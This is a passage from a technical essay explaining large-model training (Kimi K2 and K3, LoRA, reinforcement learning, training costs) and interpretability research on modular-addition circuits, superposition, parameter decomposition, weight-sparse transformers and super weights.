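QK-Clip had to adjust only a small proportion of heads. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (charles2530, 2025), a Chinese commentary on the report, relays from the report's appendix that 12.7% of heads exceeded the limit at least once in the first 70,000 updates and none did afterwards. The maximum score in the full run rose quickly to 100, stayed there for about 30% of training and then fell without further adjustment. The loss had no sudden jumps throughout the run. The run that went wrong was of a smaller model, so this doesn't prove that K2 would have failed without QK-Clip, and few companies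 would pay for a second run of K2's size to test that.

### What changed in Kimi K3

Moonshot released a larger successor in July 2026. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Share used per token | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
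| Experts to choose from in a layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 16 |
| Attention heads in a layer | 64 | 96 |
| Learning rate after warm-up | Constant, then falling | Falling along a cosine curve |
| Optimizer | Muon with QK-Clip | Muon applied to each head separately |

The learning-rate entry for K3 comes from *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Tim Rots, 2026), which rebuilt the design in code from the technical report. Rots added up the sizes of all the matrices and got 2.778 trillion parameters, in line with Moonshot's figure. He trained only very small versions, so he checked the description of the model but not its performance.

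The change to Muon affects matrices that hold the weights of many attention heads side by side. If Muon equalizes the directions of such a matrix as a whole, the update for one head depends on the gradients of the others. K3's version treats each head's part as a separate matrix. Moonshot, writing as Kimi (2026), claims that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. That figure covers changes to the architecture, the data and the training method together, so it doesn't show how much the change to Muon contributed.

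According to Kimi's model card, K3 was also trained for quantization from supervised fine-tuning onwards, since users would run the model with 4-bit weights. The weights could then settle at values that still work after rounding. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 TB, compared with 5.6 TB at 2 bytes each.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

A pretrained model continues text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on examples of good responses. The loss and its slope at the logits are the same as in pretraining, but there is much less text, and it is chosen much more carefully. The learning rate is usually lower, so that the new examples don't overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

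Ordinary text contains few examples of a model using software tools, so the Kimi Team generated its own to train K2. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and had language models attempt tasks with them in simulated settings. Another model graded the attempts, and the team kept only the successful ones as training data. The team used Muon for this fine-tuning as well, because it had found in earlier work that models pretrained with Muon respond best to fine-tuning with Muon.

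Full fine-tuning of a model this large needs a cluster, since the computer must hold a gradient and the optimizer's running values for every weight. Storing K2's weights and gradients alone took about 6 TB of memory across 256 graphics chips. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues, who introduced it in *LoRA* (2021), keep the original matrix W fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

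W′ = W + B·A

If W has 7,168 rows and columns, it holds about 51 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 7,168 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 7,168 columns, so together they hold about 115,000 weights, or 0.2% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, developers can permanently add the product of B and A to W, or distribute B and A as a small separate file that works only with the original model.

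This saving makes the adapter less flexible. With a rank of 8, it can alter the matrix's output in only eight independent directions, however large the numbers in B and A become. This is often enough for a new style or a narrow task, but may be too little for learning a large body of new facts.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and a program scores them. K2's training included mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks that the computer checked by running tests. The testing system could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once. For work with no single correct answer, such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own responses against written criteria.

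A common form of the method compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If the model makes four attempts and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program multiplies the usual slopes by these differences. For a token that had a probability of 0.2, the usual slope at its logit is −0.8. In the correct attempt, the slope becomes −0.8 × 0.75 = −0.6, which makes the token more likely. In a wrong attempt, it becomes −0.8 × −0.25 = 0.2, which makes the token less likely.

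If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. The Kimi Team therefore selected moderately difficult problems, which the fine-tuned model could solve some of the time.

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a model's weights nearly unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed appreciably, and these were spread through nearly all the matrices rather than concentrated in a few layers. When the researchers repeated the training but let only those weights change, they got almost the same model.

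They suggest that the model needs only small corrections because it trains on text close to what it would already write. They found that explicit measures to keep the model near its starting point made little difference. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing that the small number of changed weights is partly an illusion. In their account, reinforcement learning favours particular regions of the pretrained matrices, away from the directions in which those matrices act most strongly. Weights elsewhere also receive updates, but these are too small to register in a 2-byte format.

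Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000001, and AdamW moves a weight by roughly that amount per update. When weights are rounded to bfloat16, a weight of 0.5 has to rise by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, which would take some 2,000 updates in the same direction. A weight of 0.001 needs only about four. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy in which the tiny changes accumulate, but the 2-byte file that the developer releases leaves out changes too small to alter the rounded value.

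The released model works without those hidden changes, so the visible ones must be enough to produce its new behaviour. Researchers still disagree about why training changes those weights and not others. The same regions change from run to run, even with different data and algorithms. Zhu and colleagues have the better explanation for this result, since all the runs start from the same pretrained matrices.

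The changed weights do not hold a model's reasoning ability by themselves. They work only in combination with the rest, and other changes can have much the same effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates ran in nearly every direction available to each matrix, and a low-rank adapter cannot reproduce such updates. Yet in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab matched full reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with adapters of rank 1.

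### The cost of training and the cost of a copy

The cost of K2's pretraining can be roughly estimated from the amount of computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight used on each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. K2 uses 32.6 billion weights per token and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which required about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot used Nvidia's H800 chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, around 40% of its rated maximum, the run would take 2.1 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $4 million.

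This figure is similar to the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for training a model with about as many active weights. DeepSeek noted that its figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of preparing the data.

The leading closed-weight models cost far more. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computing for xAI's Grok 4 alone cost about $490 million. Pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several large models, among them GPT-4, according to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Most of the rest went on chips and other hardware, and only 2% to 6% on energy. They also found that the cost of hardware and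 energy for the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027.

All of this spending produces a file that anyone with access can copy. Transferring K2's 2.1 TB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than five hours, and a portable drive that can hold them costs a few hundred dollars. The copy is identical to the original, and whoever makes it pays nothing towards the failed experiments, data or salaries behind it.

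Running the copy is more expensive. For K3, Kimi recommends at least 64 closely connected chips. But people can rent chips by the hour, and they need them only while they are using the model.

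## How a small network that adds numbers modulo 113 stores the method in its weights

Nobody can say what most of Kimi K2's trillion weights do, but Neel Nanda and four colleagues worked out in detail how the trained weights of one very small network produce the right answers. Their analysis appears in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the paper whose list of matrices was given earlier. The network adds numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37.

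### The task and the network

The network receives two numbers and an equals sign as tokens and has to predict the sum modulo 113. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, an MLP of 512 neurons, and about 226,000 weights in all. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest to test whether it had learned to add or had only stored the examples.

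Each of the 40,000 updates used all the training pairs. The optimizer was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so the decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per update, fifty times as much as in most of K2's pretraining. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 700 updates.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 updates, although the training had not changed. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 but did not identify the mechanism behind it.

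### Adding by going around a circle

Each number has its own row in the embedding matrix. The values in each column rise and fall in a regular pattern from the entry for 0 to the entry for 112. Nanda and colleagues analysed the columns with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to a significant degree, and the later matrices made real use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles between 0 and 113.

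The information about addition is in the pattern that 113 entries of the matrix form together, so no single entry is informative on its own. The value w1 = 2 in the two-weight network was uninformative too, because rescaling could change it freely.

A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency place each number at a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and wrapping around after a full turn handles the "modulo". The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 5. With one frequency, neighbouring numbers are then 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, whose sum is 2 modulo 5, the network would proceed as follows.

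First, the embedding gives each number its two coordinates. The number 3 is at 216°, with a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of −0.588. The number 4 is at 288°, with a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of −0.951.

Next, the attention heads and the MLP combine the coordinates using two identities from trigonometry, in which A and B are the two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809

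sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 (allowing for rounding)

These are the coordinates of 144°, the position of the number 2.

Finally, the output weights compare this point with the position C of every possible answer, using a third identity:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C

The values of cos C and sin C are the same for every input, so the network can store them as weights. For the answer 2, they are −0.809 and 0.588, and the logit is 0.654 + 0.346 = 1. The full set of logits is

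| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The middle step is the difficult one because it needs products such as cos A · cos B, and a weighted sum can't multiply two inputs together. Attention can, since a head multiplies the values it collects by fractions that depend on the input. Two of the four heads did this approximately, and the other two made the embeddings larger. The bend in ReLU lets the neurons approximate products too.

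One frequency isn't enough to distinguish the correct answer clearly. With frequency 14, moving eight numbers along the circle makes 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by eight would get a logit of 0.998 when the correct answer gets 1. The other four frequencies separate the two, because all five waves peak together only at the correct answer. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by eight would score 1.4.

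### Testing the explanation by removing frequencies

Waves in the weights show only that the network could use this method, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether it does by removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss. The MLP's output matrix and the unembedding matrix together turn the activations of 512 neurons into 113 logits. If the explanation is right, the network should need only ten directions of the combined matrix, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

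| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without these ten directions the network did worse than chance, since guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing any of the other 51 did not. The improvements in the second and third rows matter little, because the original network already gave the correct answer a probability of more than 0.9999997.

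The explanation is slightly incomplete. A formula based on a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but less in the other 79. The five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Even so, few claims about what a trained network computes have held up when tested this directly.

### Memorizing first, adding later

Once the researchers knew the final method, they used two measures to look for early traces of it in copies of the network saved partway through training. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only the five final frequencies in the logits, so this loss falls as the adding method starts to work. To compute the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on the training pairs, which shows how well it could do by memorization alone.

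| Phase | Updates | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Forming the circuit | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Removing the memorized part | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So the adding method grew gradually over thousands of updates while the usual measurements hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes these results and explains that the network still gave wrong answers to unseen pairs because the memorized part added noise to the logits. Accuracy on those pairs rose suddenly once the noise was small enough for the waves to outweigh it.

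Weight decay drove the change. Memorisation and the wave method both fit the training pairs, but the wave method does so with smaller weights. Once the training loss is near zero, its gradient is tiny, and weight decay shifts the network towards the method that needs less weight. The sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit was forming, then fell sharply during the last phase. Grokking took much longer with weaker decay, and did not occur without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. With enough training pairs, the network improved on seen and unseen pairs at the same time.

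These measures can be calculated only once the final frequencies are known, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Which frequencies emerge depends on chance at the start. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a simpler network without attention, explains their emergence by a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which training strengthens the parts of a network that happen to start with favourable random weights.

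### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also place numbers on circles but add them by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the method described above, which they call the Clock. In the other, attention always mixed the two numbers in the same proportions, so it couldn't multiply them, and the network used a method they named the Pizza.

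The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. In the modulo 5 example, 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint is at 252°. Doubling this angle gives 504°, which is 144° after a full turn, the position of 2. For 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, the midpoint is at 72°, exactly opposite, and doubling the angle gives 144° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to identify this line, which requires absolute values rather than products. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

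The Pizza method works less well when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network should therefore produce smaller logits for such pairs, while a Clock network's logits should not depend on the distance between the two numbers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left in its embedding matrix and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

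Both networks have circles in their embedding matrices, so someone who looked only at those weights would have concluded that both used the same method. Varying the strength of attention and the width of the network produced abrupt switches from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others arranged the numbers in a line or a more complicated curve.

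Researchers have since looked for a common principle behind these methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* extends the Clock to other kinds of combination, such as applying two reorderings of a set of objects one after the other. The extended method represents each element as a matrix and multiplies two matrices where the Clock adds two angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions for modular addition. Those solutions differ widely in how many frequencies they use. Earlier work had found three to eight in transformers, but about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in networks without attention, which would be 56 for modulo 113. A common description would advance the theory, but someone who wants to know which sums a particular network gets wrong would still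 have to find out whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

### Why the same approach fails on a language model

The addition network does only one task, and the researchers could recognize its method because mathematicians already knew it. A language model uses one set of weights for a great many tasks, most of which have no known formula.

Much of the difficulty comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network makes use of, such as "this text is French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how this works in very small networks. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three features. It can assign them three directions 120° apart:

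| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to the first number | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight to the second number | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that feature's weights, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each appears at half its strength. The arrangement therefore works well when features are rare and seldom occur together, as is true of most properties of text. But the first number carries information about all three features, so it has no single meaning on its own.

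Superposition also produces large weights that serve no purpose. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Multiplying the matrices along the direct path from input to output shows how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. For "IN", the strongest connection is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection exists because 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so strengthening one connection disturbs others. Later parts of the model usually outweigh it.

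Writing out all such connections turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. The helpful connections among the rest still outnumbered the original parameters, so the cleaned-up description was longer than the model.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition as likely in real networks, but the neat geometric arrangements as much less certain. Many researchers try to untangle features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to rewrite a model's activations using a few features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described just as sparsely in terms of its MLP neurons, which suggests that neurons may be less tangled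 than people had assumed.

### Splitting the weights into components

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, not the weights that produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) proposed splitting the weights themselves into components that must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

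The matrix from the explanation of Muon, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), shows why the first condition isn't enough. It is the sum of two simple pieces, one with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and the other with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). It can also be split into its top row and its bottom row. Suppose the inputs are always either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The first piece turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), the correct result, and the second turns it into zero. For (1, −1), the first piece gives zero and the second gives the correct result, (1, −1). One piece of the first split is therefore enough for each input, while the split into rows always requires both.

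Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to an output. It then trains the top few components to reproduce that output on their own. It found the correct components in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. It needs too much memory for much larger networks, because every component is as big as the whole network, so splitting a model into 1,000 components takes the memory of 1,000 models. The results also depended heavily on the settings.

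Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation required enough to handle slightly larger networks. Each component is a rank-1 matrix that acts on one direction of the input and produces one direction of output. A separate network predicts which components matter for a given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted the method to transformers.

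In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the first decomposition of a nearly complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split about 28 million of them, in every matrix except the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 components. Only about 10,000 of these components did anything, and each token required 205 on average.

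The main change was a stricter test of whether a component is unnecessary. If one component raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would classify both as unnecessary, even though removing either one alone would change the output considerably. The new method therefore weakens the supposedly unnecessary components in many combinations, including some that an optimizer picks to change the output as much as possible, and trains the components so that the output stays the same.

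The decomposition only partly passed this test. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and the full set of components gave 2.72. With only the components marked as necessary for each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output changed moderately when the optimizer had 20 steps to find a damaging combination and completely when it had 160, so some components marked as unnecessary still matter in certain combinations.

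Many of the components were still easy to interpret. One pair in the attention matrices detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". Many others were spread over several heads, so studying heads individually would have missed them. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the output direction of a single component by hand, which altered the model's predictions of emoticons as intended.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to just one matrix of a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the components to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the whole model's, and linked each component to a feature in the activations. In one test, a language model had to pick out the odd one among five text samples, four that activated a component and one that didn't. For a matrix from Google's Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, the language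 model chose correctly 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with those from the April method. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that components add up to the original weights and remain removable in any combination. Their components are easier to label, but there is less assurance that the labels describe what the model itself does.

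### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After every AdamW update, the training program set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. It kept fewer entries as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

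The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, fixing the activations of everything else at their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss.

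The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark.

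Another circuit decides whether a list in a program should end with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a second checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in the paper, because they used the weights to predict a fault they didn't know about and then confirmed it.

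A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. The team hasn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Each circuit also took a researcher about a day of work, and more complex ones would need automated help. AI systems might provide some of that help, since GPT-6 Astra has already repaired a small Qwen model by changing its weights directly.

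A small circuit that does a task may still not be the one the model uses. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It also ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, where the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units for a sensible version of the task.

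In a second test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The researcher searched for circuits using sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model handled most of those sentences correctly. These results are evidence against the search procedure, not against sparse training, and they don't undermine the bracket result, which Gao and colleagues checked on the complete model.

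Sparse training seems to make even single weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it examined.

To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Both experiments used the same dense model, which had only four layers, and the team thinks interpreting a whole frontier model this way is infeasible. They suggest training bridged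 models on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

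## One weight that a language model cannot lose

The work of a language model is spread over so many weights that losing almost any one of them hardly matters, but some models have a weight they can't work without. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one in Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Setting this one number, out of nearly 7 billion, to zero made the model produce gibberish.

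They measured the damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model that always divided its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
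| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Set 7,000 other large weights to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Set the super weight to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |

Most of the tasks are multiple-choice, and random guessing would score about 29% on average. In the one task without fixed options, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so its size alone does not explain its importance.

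### From the weight to the output

The super weight is in the output matrix of the MLP in the model's third layer. Each number that this matrix adds to the residual stream is a sum over neurons of each neuron's activation times a weight. Suppose three neurons have activations of 0.5, −0.2 and 40, and their weights to one position in the stream are 0.03, 0.05 and 2. The sum is 0.015 − 0.01 + 80 = 80.005, and nearly all of it comes from the third neuron. If one enormous activation enters the matrix and one enormous value comes out, the weight that connects them is probably responsible.

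Yu and colleagues used this to find the weight. They ran a single prompt through Llama-7B and recorded the largest values entering and leaving each MLP output matrix. In the third layer, the largest input value jumped at neuron 7,003 and the largest output value jumped at position 3,968 in the stream. These two numbers locate the weight in the matrix. In other models, they repeated the search after removing each weight they found, until the large values had mostly gone. Most models had three or fewer super weights, but Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had six.

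The enormous value, which researchers call a massive activation, stays in the residual stream because later layers only add to the stream and add little at that position. It has the same size and position regardless of the prompt. Setting the super weight to zero shrank the activation by 75%. When the researchers restored the activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so losing the activation accounts for about two fifths of the drop in accuracy. The weight also contributes to the stream at all the other tokens, and this experiment did not restore those contributions.

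Removing the super weight shifts output probability from meaningful words to very common tokens. "The" became about twice as likely, the full stop five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains what a massive activation does between these two points. Before each attention or MLP step, the model rescales the token's vector to a standard length. A vector of (2000, 1, −3, 2) becomes about (2, 0.001, −0.003, 0.002). Almost nothing remains of the token's own content, so the attention heads receive nearly the same vector for every token with a massive activation. These tokens are mostly punctuation marks and the first token of the text. A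 head's fractions have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and many heads then give most of their attention to one of these tokens, which researchers call an attention sink.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this link in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Changing one number in the first token's vector, just before an early MLP, switched off the massive activations. The first token then received about 0.46 of the attention in the next layer, down from 0.89. So this model's sink depends partly on massive activations, but the experiment doesn't show that a weaker sink makes "the" and the comma more likely.

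### What later work confirmed

Newer models now matter more than Llama-7B. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal on five models, using published weight locations, and all five collapsed. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Removing one from Mistral-7B made its perplexity too large to compute. The larger OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 73.3%, although its perplexity rose to 42,024. Ranking four given answers is evidently easier for a damaged model than writing text.

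In five other models, removing the two largest weights had no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but the evidence is weak because they chose the weights by size rather than by looking for massive activations. One of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, does have massive activations, so the original search method might still find a super weight there.

Mixture-of-experts models provide more informative evidence. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post from the company Ceramic AI, Wesel (2025) ran the original search on four of them and set the candidate weights to zero. Only Alibaba's Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently, after losing three weights in three different experts. These experts are among the few "super experts" that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes as pivotal to such models. Wesel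 suggests that the other models are protected because their training spreads tokens more evenly among the experts, but he couldn't afford the training runs needed to test this. Moonlight, an earlier Moonshot model trained with Muon, kept writing coherently, which makes a super weight in Kimi K2 less likely but doesn't rule one out.

A model can also do without massive activations if its developers design it differently. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. In the standard design, the largest activation reached 3,818. Adding a rescaling step after each attention and MLP step reduced it to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 without improving the model.

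The positions of massive activations depend on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The copies had no position in common among their three largest. In the copy they followed most closely, the three positions that ended up largest had emerged after about 4,000 of 143,000 updates. A damaged model also does not need the same weight back. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes an experiment that set one of OLMo-1B's super weights to zero and trained a small patch to compensate. The patch formed a new circuit spread over many weights.

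### Steep and flat directions

A standard formula estimates sensitivity in the numerical sense. If δ is a list of small changes, one for each weight, then

change in loss ≈ g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, and g·δ is the sum of each weight's slope times its change. H, the Hessian, is a table of the loss's curvature, meaning how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. By the end of training, g is close to zero, because otherwise further updates would still lower the loss. How much harm a change does then depends on the curvature.

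In the two-weight network from earlier, with x = 2 and a target of 2, the loss for positive weights is 2(w1·w2 − 1)². At w1 = w2 = 1, the loss and both slopes are zero, and every entry of H is 4. The three changes below use steps of 0.1:

| Change | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise w1 only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Raise both weights | 0.08 | 0.0882 |
| Raise w1 and lower w2 | 0 | 0.0002 |

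Raising both weights is a steep direction, while raising one and lowering the other is a flat one, because the product w1·w2 hardly changes. Moving in the steep direction does 441 times as much harm as moving equally far in the flat one. A list of each weight's own curvature would miss this difference, because it depends on how the two weights change together. The full table of curvatures, with an entry for every pairing of weights, would have 10²⁴ entries for a model with a trillion weights, so researchers can only estimate parts of it.

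A weight that multiplies a large activation tends to have high curvature. As the first example neuron showed, changing a weight shifts the output in proportion to that weight's input. With a squared loss, the curvature grows with the square of the input, so an input of 40 gives 1,600 times the curvature of an input of 1. Subramanian and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why important weights are hard to train on their own. They trained only the 4,096 largest candidates for super weights in OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, freezing the rest of the model. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised it to 64.2%, but they ran this comparison only once.

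The formula holds only for small changes, and setting a super weight to zero is a large one. Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 and found that making them somewhat larger improved accuracy very slightly. The effect is probably small because of rescaling. When one number already makes up almost all of a token's vector, increasing that number hardly changes the rescaled vector. A model may therefore tolerate moderate changes to a weight that it can't lose, but only testing can show how large those changes can be.

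### Rounding every weight

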